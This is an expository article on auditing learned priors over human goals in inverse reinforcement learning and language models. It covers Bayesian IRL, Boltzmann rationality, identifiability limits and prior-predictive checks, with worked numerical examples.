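# Auditing what learned priors assume about human goals

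## Learned priors over human goals and where they come from

A prior over human goals is the weight a computer system gives each possible goal before it has any evidence about the person. Systems that act for people need one because people seldom spell out their goals. A household robot may record someone fetching a cup, or a chatbot may receive a few answers that a user preferred to others, and the system must infer the person's goal from this limited evidence. When the evidence fits several goals, as it usually does, the prior determines which one the system pursues.

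Engineers used to write priors over human goals by hand. Many systems now learn them in training, from data on earlier users or from very large amounts of text, and no document lists what the resulting prior contains. Auditing a learned prior means finding out what it assumes before anyone relies on the system.

### From behaviour to goals

Much of the work on this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each outcome or action by how much somebody wants it, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead starts from demonstrations, which are observed examples of behaviour, and tries to infer the reward function behind them.

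In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviours equally good. To choose a single function, they added a heuristic that picks the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

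In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on the single answer and spread weight over many reward functions, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(behaviour)

P(goal) is the prior. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if the person had that goal. The left-hand side, P(goal | behaviour), is the posterior, the weight on each goal given the observed behaviour. P(behaviour) is the same for every goal and only makes the weights add up to one.

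Ramachandran and Amir also proposed several priors for different situations. A uniform prior treats all rewards within a range alike and suits a programmer with no idea what to expect. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior puts most of its weight near zero, which fits problems where most states hardly matter. A Beta prior has peaks at the low and high ends, for problems where a few target states matter a great deal and the rest do not. Because these priors are explicit, anyone can read them and object to them. Ramachandran and Amir then proved that, when the demonstrator behaves optimally and the whole policy is available, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns exactly the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, so its heuristic was implicitly a prior too.

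Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Every learner has some, and a prior is one way to describe it.

The likelihood, for its part, needs a theory of how people act on their goals. The three in common use, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a relative of it called causal entropy maximisation. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

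P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The person chooses at random when the rationality parameter β is zero, and comes closer to always choosing the best option as β grows towards infinity.

Two arguments lead to the Boltzmann rule. One starts from Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the Boltzmann rule follows, as derived in *LESS is More* (2020). The other, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), assumes that a person's choices are on average within some error of the best available, and as little else as possible. This also gives the Boltzmann rule, with β falling as the tolerated error grows.

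The Boltzmann rule is still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a prior over rewards with the standard Boltzmann likelihood. Language-model developers also depend on the rule. Text generation has no built-in score (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*), so developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between responses. The usual formula for those comparisons is the Boltzmann rule with two options. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice is to fix one β for all the feedback.

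### Two cups

Suppose a system considers only two goals, "wants the near cup" and "wants a blue cup", with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A person takes the near cup, which is also the blue one. This choice is equally likely under both goals, so multiplying each weight by the likelihood and rescaling gives the same weights as before. Repeating the scene a hundred times would not change them.

Now someone moves the blue cup to the far side of the table and puts a plain one near, and the person reaches across for the blue cup. Suppose the cup that satisfies the person's goal is worth 2 more than the other, and β is 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, the person makes this choice with probability 0.88 if they want blue, and with probability 0.12 if they want the near cup and choose blue by mistake. The weight on "blue" becomes 0.1 × 0.88 ÷ (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 0.45.

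| What the person does | Probability if "near" | Probability if "blue" | Weight on "blue" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.10 |
| Takes the near cup, which is blue | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Takes the blue cup, now the far one | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Does the same again | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Each telling choice multiplies the odds on "blue" by about 7.4, whatever the prior, so the prior determines how many telling choices it takes to reach a given weight on "blue". If the system had started with 0.01 on "blue", two telling choices would have raised the weight only to about 0.36, and a third to 0.80. A system with only a few demonstrations may never get three clean tests of the same question. Theorists have proved that no such test exists for some pairs of goals.

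### What a prior can assume

The 0.9 in the example is an assumption about which goals are common. This is the part of a prior that most people think of, and the easiest to state.

The example also makes an equally important assumption about how faithfully behaviour reflects goals. A single reach for the far blue cup takes the weight on "blue" to 0.86 when β is 2, but only to 0.23 when β is one half. Strictly speaking, β belongs to the likelihood, but nobody knows its true value either, and Ramachandran and Amir concede in a footnote that a full treatment would condition on it. In a trained network, the distinction between prior and likelihood mostly disappears. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that training sets the balance between the two, and that users have no direct control over it.

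The Boltzmann rule has a duplicates problem, which *LESS is More* takes from earlier critics of Luce. Adding a copy of an option distorts the probabilities. If a second plain cup is placed beside the near one, the same reach for the far blue cup raises the weight on "blue" to 0.58 instead of 0.45, although nothing about the person has changed. A more serious problem is that people can err systematically. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a short-sighted person who heads for a modest reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the person's planning range. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the modest reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Across the paper's simulations, the damage from assuming the wrong kind of irrationality was much greater than the differences that the irrationalities themselves made.

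If nine in ten people in the training data want the near cup, a prior of 0.9 for that cup is accurate on average, but everyone in the remaining tenth has to act against it twice before the system favours the other cup. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) criticises standard meta-learning for maximising average performance, which favours the majority and neglects users with unusual needs. It proposes giving more weight in training to the users the model fits worst. This changes which people the prior serves, but somebody still has to judge whether the new mix of users is the right one.

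### Priors from meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks or people so that it can learn a new one from few examples. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), dates from 2017 and uses two nested loops. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applied MAML to inferring goals.

Call the network's shared starting parameters θ. The inner loop takes a few demonstrations of one task and adjusts the parameters to fit them:

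φ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the current reward function explains the demonstrations, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. The result, φ, is a reward function for that one task. The outer loop then tests φ on demonstrations of the same task that the inner loop did not use, adds up the losses over all the tasks, and changes θ to lower the total. Because only performance after adaptation counts, θ has to be a good starting point but need not describe anybody well beforehand. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) describes such a starting point as having parameters "close" to the best ones for many tasks.

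Cai and colleagues' system for personalising language models treats each user as a task and scores responses with a weighted sum of several base reward functions. The inner loop adjusts the weights to fit one user's few comparisons, and the outer loop updates both the starting weights and the base functions. The starting weights are the closest thing the system has to a prior, because they apply to a user who has not yet expressed a preference.

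The starting point θ can be called a prior because a few small steps from it can reach only nearby reward functions, so the method in effect treats those as more probable. Xu and colleagues borrow a theorem showing that, for linear models, a few steps of adaptation find exactly the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The prior's spread depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. For deep networks, they call this interpretation "a coarse approximation".

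### Priors from pretraining

A language model gets its prior over human goals from pretraining, without anyone arranging people into tasks. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. People wrote most of that text while wanting things, and in it they ask, complain, thank, haggle and give reasons. To predict such text well, the model has to learn many regularities about what people want and how they try to get it.

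These regularities come into play through in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed the reading that much later work has followed. Their illustration is a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaking off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability. Xie and colleagues suppose that each document in the training text has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, and that a model must infer this concept in order to continue the document. At a prompt it makes the same inference from the examples:

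P(output | prompt) = the sum, over all concepts, of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the last factor contains a prior over concepts, set by how often each concept appeared in pretraining. If the concepts are goals, this is the same calculation as the one with the cups. The model doesn't have to name a goal, because its predictions already average over the possible goals.

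Xie and colleagues proved their result for an idealised case in which hidden Markov models, a simple kind of statistical process, generate the documents and the language model has learned the distribution exactly. The proof that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate also requires the true concept to be distinguishable from the others, which it isn't when the near cup is also the blue one. Their experiments used a small synthetic dataset.

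*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) starts from the training objective. Training a model to minimise its average error over many tasks, each with a few examples, pushes it towards the Bayes-optimal predictor, which by definition has the lowest possible average error. The paper divides the model's error into its gap from that predictor, which more training data narrows, and uncertainty about the task at hand, which only more examples can reduce. The analysis covers regression problems and a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. The paper also connects in-context learning to the two loops, with pretraining as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner one.

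*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to practical large language models. Evidence on whether real models follow it is mixed so far. In *AutoElicit* (2024), for example, a language model's updating agreed with Bayes' rule on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset.

### Why the weights do not show the prior

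Ramachandran and Amir's prior is a formula on its own line of the program, but a trained network has no line that states its prior. Wakayama and Suzuki's model learns a map from examples to predictions. It is not given the prior over tasks, and is trained only to imitate the answers that prior would produce. Zhu and colleagues describe the prior as "baked into model weights" and the hidden variable it ranges over as implicit, so an inspector would not know what list of goals to look for.

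Zhu and colleagues got around this by putting the prior in the prompt instead of the weights. They trained a small transformer from scratch to treat 20 example datasets at the start of its prompt as specifying the prior. On regression problems like those in training, its predictions closely matched a full Bayesian calculation. A developer can change the prior by changing the examples, but only in a model trained this way.

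The training data may be an unreliable guide to a network's learned prior, as a dispute over artificial languages suggests. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used MAML to train a network on many small formal languages, with simple ones more frequent, and concluded that they had distilled a Bayesian preference for simplicity into it. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested this by meta-training on a single language. If the network copied the distribution of its training tasks, it would put all its prior weight on that language, and its performance on others should collapse. Instead, one well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000. The researchers conclude that the network had acquired reusable mechanisms, such as a counter. In their view, meta-training does instil a prior, but that prior may not resemble the training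 distribution or be interpretable.

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, deny that MAML distils a prior in the usual sense. McCoy and Griffiths let their network adapt to each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through its examples. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 test languages, most visibly where the test strings were new to it. A true Bayesian learner would normally not overfit, however long it trained.

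Both studies concern small recurrent networks and strings of letters, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to human goals. But the point about stopping does not depend on the subject matter. Xu and colleagues found that a reward model meta-trained with one adaptation step kept improving when it was used with up to 20 steps. With the same weights, each number of steps allows the model to reach a different range of reward functions, and so amounts to a different prior. An inspector who had every parameter would therefore still need to know the adaptation procedure.

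The parameters also have no labels. The starting weights in Cai and colleagues' system are a short list of numbers, but each number multiplies a base function that training has also shaped and nobody has named. Researchers have tools for breaking a network's internal activity into more legible pieces, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook of deep-learning theory, treats the resulting diagrams as "hypotheses about computation" that need testing by intervention. It also warns that an assumption may still be there when a search of the network finds nothing, because the search may have used the wrong layer or the wrong data.

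## What demonstrations can and cannot correct

Demonstrations can correct a mistaken prior only where the competing goals predict different behaviour. To see why, write Bayes' rule once for goal A and once for goal B, and divide one equation by the other. P(behaviour) cancels, which leaves

P(A | behaviour) ÷ P(B | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | A) ÷ P(behaviour | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

The data appear only in the first bracket, the likelihood ratio. For independent observations, this is the product of the ratios for each observation. If each observation is equally probable under A and B, every ratio is 1 and so is the product, however many demonstrations the system has seen. The ratio of the posterior weights then equals the ratio of the prior weights, as it did while the near cup was also the blue one.

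Demonstrations that don't favour goal A over goal B can still change the probability of each. Suppose A starts at 0.09, B at 0.01 and a third goal at 0.90, and the demonstrations then rule out the third goal. A rises to 0.90 and B to 0.10. The system is now confident of A, but its preference for A over B comes entirely from the prior. A goal that starts at zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

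When two goals predict different choices, enough demonstrations can outweigh the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for the prior ratio and one for each observation. If A is the person's real goal, each observation adds a positive amount on average, so the evidence for A keeps growing while the prior's contribution stays the same size. In the two-cup example with β at 1, each telling choice by a person who wants blue adds 1.52 on average. Prior odds of a million to one against "blue" contribute −13.8, so about nine such choices would cancel them. But if one goal gives a choice a probability of 51% and the other 49%, each observation adds only about 0.0008. Cancelling even a 9-to-1 prior then takes about 2,700 observations, so a system that sees only ten demonstrations can barely distinguish the two goals.

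The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. A rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require would give the same predictions, so no experiment could change the relative probability of the two theories, and nobody would need one. The difference matters for goals because a machine that serves a person acts on the goal it has inferred, and two goals that explain the same behaviour can call for very different actions.

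### Any goal fits any behaviour

Moving the blue cup solved the problem in the two-cup example, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no rearrangement of the scene would distinguish some pairs of goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state). The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, p(R), but knows all of it from the start, so a shortage of data can't explain any failure to infer R.

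They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Other pairs of planner and reward function fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
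| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Anything except what the person does |
| The person's real planner, reversed | The person's real reward, negated | Whatever the person wants least |

The last row works because two negations cancel. The reversed planner, −p, treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). A person who wants something and pursues it fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and pursues it equally badly.

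Armstrong and Mindermann give a less abstract example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. In this situation, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

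Every pair of planner and reward function that fits the observed policy gives it a probability of 1, so the posterior over those pairs is the prior, rescaled. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the likelihood of a policy under a given reward function is an average over planners. That average is undefined without a prior over planners.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

Regret is the gap between what the best policy would earn under the person's real reward function and what the machine's policy earns. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

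To see where the half comes from, suppose policies can earn between 0 and 10 under R, and the machine's policy earns 7. If the person wants R, the regret is 3. If the person wants −R, the best policy earns 0 and the machine's earns −7, so the regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to the full range of 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the person wants R or −R.

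How likely this worst case is depends on how much weight −R deserves, which the theorem does not determine. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, saw little novelty in this part because Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, and considered the result on simplicity the main contribution.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes an object. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the first three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few more instructions,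 so those pairs are close to the minimum complexity.

The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's weight. If the reversed pair needs three more bits, the odds against it are 8 to 1, and nothing the person does changes them. The proof does not show that the true pair is shorter.

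These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as negation are short. Somebody could contrive a language in which the true pair has the shortest code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the planner-reward pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, because an accurate planner has to contain a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions.

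Showing that the true pair is complex does not complete the argument, because the shortest program that produces the same behaviour may be just as complex, and may even be the true pair. The NeurIPS reviewer also questioned the submitted version's assumption about complexity, though Armstrong and Mindermann's reply seemed convincing. But the case for caution does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair is the simplest, the reversed pair is almost as simple.

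Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any system that infers goals needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. In a system with a learned prior, the prior supplies these assumptions, whether or not anyone intended it to.

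### What the standard models leave open

Fixing the planner in advance rules out the reversed pair. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, R and −R lead to different behaviour unless all policies are equally good. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out what remains undetermined under each of the three standard models, even with unlimited data.

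Under Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. The amount added on entering a state is cancelled by the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the change doesn't favour any policy over another. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Under the optimality model, behaviour determines much less about the reward function, because any change that keeps the same actions optimal is allowed.

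None of this does much harm if the system uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. The Boltzmann and entropy models still recover the correct ranking of all policies. The optimality model recovers the best policies if the demonstrator uses every optimal action.

Ambiguity about a person's values becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability, and a person is indifferent between pressing the button and walking away, which is worth 0. Tea could be worth k and coffee −k, for any k. If the machine then changes to give tea 51% of the time, pressing the button is worth 0.02k, which is 20 if k is 1,000 and −20 if k is −1,000. The person's earlier behaviour fits both values of k, so it can't show whether they would now want to press the button.

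A small change in the discount factor can cause the same problem. If the system learns a reward function under γ₁ and uses it under γ₂, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Each step leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ, which can be large even when γ₁ and γ₂ are close, because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate prove the general result using a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If even one action in one state has different effects in the new environment, any given behaviour is consistent with two reward functions whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

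### Errors in the model of the person

Real people do not follow any of the standard models exactly, so Skalse and Abate also asked which errors in a model are harmless. They found that no errors are harmless in the optimality model. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. A wrong β only rescales the reward function when data is unlimited, but it matters a great deal when a system has seen only one or two choices. Causal entropy maximisation has a similar parameter for randomness, and only errors in that parameter are harmless.

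If a developer only needs to identify the best policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be a less accurate description of the demonstrator. It is enough that the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. People with a systematic bias can fail to meet even this weaker condition. For example, the short-sighted person in *Human irrationality* regularly heads for the smaller reward.

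All three models fail if they are even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate show that, in either case, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, which they regard as very large.

Giving the learner an inductive bias that steers it away from absurd reward functions does not remove these limits on what can be guaranteed. Skalse and Abate added such a bias to their analysis as a rule that picks one reward function from all those that fit the data, and their results about recovering the right policies, or the right ranking, did not change. Two people who behave identically give the learner identical data, so it attributes the same reward function to both. If they want different things, it is wrong about at least one of them. When Skalse and Abate instead measured error as the distance between reward functions,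 a good rule could reduce the worst error by picking something in the middle of the functions that fit, but not below half the distance between the two furthest apart.

Knowledge about the people themselves can change the results. Suppose 95% of people have reward functions in some limited set, and the learner chooses only from that set. A guarantee that holds within the set then holds for 95% of people. If everyone's k in the tea example lies between −5 and 5, the adjusted machine is worth between −0.1 and 0.1, so a mistake about k does little harm. A good learned prior can provide this protection, but only if it matches the people it will be used for. We cannot confirm that match from the demonstrations, and a prior that looks neutral needs checking as much as any other.

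### More environments, more questions, fewer planners

Watching people in more environments removes a lot of ambiguity. A second drinks machine that gave tea 60% of the time would reveal k. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's result that, if people behave optimally, observing them under every possible set of environment dynamics leaves only the scale of the reward function and an added constant unknown. Neither affects what a person prefers. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues found that combining environments also reduces the ambiguity under the entropy model.

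Both results assume a known planner. If the planner is unknown, the reversed pair matches the person's behavior in every environment. If an onlooker watched Alice play when she knew Bob's cards, and she took the money, most people would consider it settled what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this in a footnote, but point out that people who judge each other this way already make a huge number of normative assumptions.

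Somebody could also ask Alice what she wants. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that her answer is one more piece of behaviour. A system can treat it as a "speech act", like a dishonest politician's speech, and predict it without believing it. To learn what she wants from her answer, the system must first assume something about her honesty. If it assumes that nine in ten of her yes-or-no answers are true, one answer multiplies the odds in favour of what she says by 9. Her answer can then separate R from −R, and can also cover situations that never arise in the demonstrations.

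Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples, such as a statement that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, would let an AI learn from everything else people have written about preferences. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that the labels don't generalize beyond the cases they cover. More intelligence would not help then, because the categories have no clear boundaries. Pretraining gives a language model plenty of writing about preferences, but does not guarantee that the model separates preferences from biases as people would.

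In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such a gap may reveal a bias. Martin expects the system would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps less.

The remaining option is to consider fewer planners. Assuming that people are at least roughly rational rules out the reversed planner and the one that ignores rewards. But if the planners considered don't include one that makes a particular person's mistakes, that person's real planner has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Learning the planner from data might avoid this, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried.

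Even a short list of plausible planners can leave open the important question of what a person wants. Commenters on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discuss a person who drinks coffee every morning. This person may want coffee, or may want to give it up but be unable to wake without it. One commenter applies the same reasoning to heroin. People who tried it would behave as if they wanted it, so a machine could conclude that avoiding it is a mistake. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but the objection rests on a view about which desires count, and the behaviour is consistent with either position.

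### Where an audit should look

An auditor can use these results to decide which parts of a prior to examine first. For each pair of goals that matters, the auditor can compare how well each goal predicts the demonstrations the system will actually receive. If the goals differ as much as the two cups did, a dozen informative demonstrations will usually correct even a very bad prior, so there is little need to measure it precisely. If they hardly differ, the system's final answer will be close to the prior ratio.

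Different assumptions about people's goals and rationality can predict the same demonstrations. They are most dangerous when they call for different actions once the system is in use. This can happen when the system works in a changed environment, plans further ahead than the people it learned from, or treats a habit as a mistake to correct. The auditor therefore needs to know how rational the system assumes people are, as well as which goals it assumes are common.

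Testing how well the system predicts new choices will not reveal these problems. A system that attributed the reversed reward function and the reversed planner to everyone would predict every choice as accurately as one that got both right. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to look at what each system would do on a person's behalf.

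## Simulating behaviour from the prior before any data

In a prior-predictive check, an analyst simulates data from the model's own assumptions before collecting any real data, then asks whether the result resembles the world. The check is useful because few people could judge whether a distribution over reward functions is reasonable, but many more could notice something wrong in the behaviour those reward functions lead to.

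For goals, the check has four steps:

1. Draw a goal at random from the prior.
2. Use the likelihood to simulate what a person with that goal would do.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the simulated behaviour with what people plausibly do.

The simulated people follow the distribution

P(behaviour) = the sum, over all goals, of P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Bayes' rule divides by the marginal likelihood. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019) point out in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* that analysts can ignore this term when they compute a posterior. Before the data are observed, the term is the model's prediction of what they will be.

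In the two-cup example, the plain cup is near and the blue cup is far away. With a prior of 0.9 for "near" and β at 1, about 80% of the simulated people take the near cup. If someone who knows the household expects half of them to take the blue cup, an assumption must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which, because a prior of 0.82 for "near" with β at 2 also gives about 80%. Schad and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt for the general point that a prior can only be interpreted together with its likelihood.

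Simulating two choices per person distinguishes these versions. Under the first, 70% of people take the near cup both times. Under the second, 79% do, because people with a higher β slip less often. An auditor therefore learns more from simulating repeated choices by the same person than from simulating single choices.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, credit the practice of checking Bayesian models to statisticians such as Good and Crook (1974) and Box (1980). It remained a minority view. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting Bayesian statisticians who thought their models were subjective by definition, and so neither could nor should be tested. They reply that the prior is part of the model, which analysts can check against evidence. The appeal to subjectivity is even weaker for a learned prior, because such a prior may not express anyone's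 beliefs.

### A vague prior about voters

One of Gelman and Shalizi's own models shows how a prior that looks cautious can imply absurd data. It predicts whether an American votes Republican from the person's state and income:

P(votes Republican) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × income)))

Income runs from −2 to 2, and each state has a number a that measures how far it leans Republican. Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about the states puts a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each state's a. (This is an illustration, not the prior Gelman and Shalizi used.) At middle income, any a above 4.6 means that more than 99% of people vote Republican, and any a below −4.6 means that fewer than 1% do. The prior, which the analyst may think of as vague, puts 65% of its weight outside those limits. In the simulated country, middle-income voters are therefore almost unanimous in about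 two states out of three, which no American election has come close to. With a standard deviation of 1 instead, the Republican share of middle-income voters is between 10% and 90% in 97% of states.

The Boltzmann rule for two options has the same S-shaped curve, with the difference in reward in place of a + b × income. A very wide prior over rewards therefore assumes that people almost always choose the option with the higher reward. A narrow prior can rule out people who choose that consistently. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, two options can differ by at most 2, and with β at 1 nobody chooses a favourite more than 88% of the time, so the prior gives zero probability to someone who chooses it 95% of the time. A designer who picked the range for convenience might never notice this limit, but a few hundred simulated choices would show it.

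### Left or right

Absurd predictions are the easy case. Two priors can also both look neutral, predict different behaviour, and leave nobody sure which prediction is better.

A person in a corridor can turn left to reach one room or right to reach a junction leading to three others. A designer who doesn't know what people want draws each room's reward independently from the same continuous distribution and ignores the extra walking. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, so a person who heads for the best room turns right with probability 3/4, even though the designer never put a preference for turning right into the prior.

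Another designer might give equal weight to each way of behaving. A complete policy specifies a choice at the first turning and another at the junction, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 policies. Three of them turn left, so the predicted probability of turning right becomes 50%. Those three differ only in what the person would do at a junction they never reach. If the designer counts only routes an onlooker could tell apart, there are four, and the prediction returns to 75%.

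The reward prior also depends on how detailed the map is. If each room on the right has two desks and the room on the left has one, counting desks instead of rooms puts six of the seven endpoints on the right, and the prediction rises to 86%. The Boltzmann rule has a similar problem with duplicates.

With discounting, even the range of the rewards matters. Suppose the rooms on the right take one step longer to reach, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth. The delay makes those rooms less attractive if the rewards are all positive, but more attractive if they are all negative, because the person puts off something unpleasant.

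| What the designer treats as neutral | Share of people who turn right |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for each of the four rooms | 75% |
| Equal weight on each of the six policies | 50% |
| Equal chances for each of the seven desks | 86% |
| Rooms, with discounting and rewards from 0 to 1 | 67.5% |
| Rooms, with discounting and rewards from −1 to 1 | 72.5% |
| Rooms, with discounting and rewards from −1 to 0 | 77.5% |

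None of these counts is a mistake in itself. 75% is right if visitors come for all four rooms equally often, and 50% is right if half of them come to see a receptionist on the left. The designer has to know something about the building's visitors to choose a prior, and calling one "uninformative" hides this. The choice also affects what a machine does. A robot that has to open a door before the person moves would open the right-hand one under the first prior and have no reason to prefer either under the second.

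*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) recommends presenting several models when they lead to different conclusions and none is clearly better. For an auditor, that would mean running the system with each prior and recording where its actions differ.

### The bias in uniform reward priors

The corridor's bias also affects Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this prior can favour some policies over others.

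Their proof uses an environment with two states. In the first, a person can stay or move to the second. In the second, there are two actions, and both keep the person there. This gives four complete policies, so a prior that was neutral about policies would give each a weight of 1/4.

One policy is to stay in the first state and, if ever in the second, choose that state's first action. When the discount factor is close to 1, only the rewards that a person collects repeatedly matter. The policy is then optimal only if staying is at least as good as the second state's first action, and that action is at least as good as the second. Three independent draws fall into any particular order with probability 1/6, so the policy gets 1/6 of the weight. By symmetry, the other policy that stays also gets 1/6, and the two that leave get 1/3 each. The prior predicts that two people in three will leave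 the first state, because the second state offers two chances of a high reward and the first offers only one.

Rewards that depend only on the state, which Ramachandran and Amir used, can lead a prior to rule out some behaviour entirely. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a person can stay in either of two states or switch to the other. Always switching is optimal only if the two states are exactly equally good, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. A system that combined this prior with the assumption of perfect optimality would give no weight to the possibility that someone likes pacing between two rooms.

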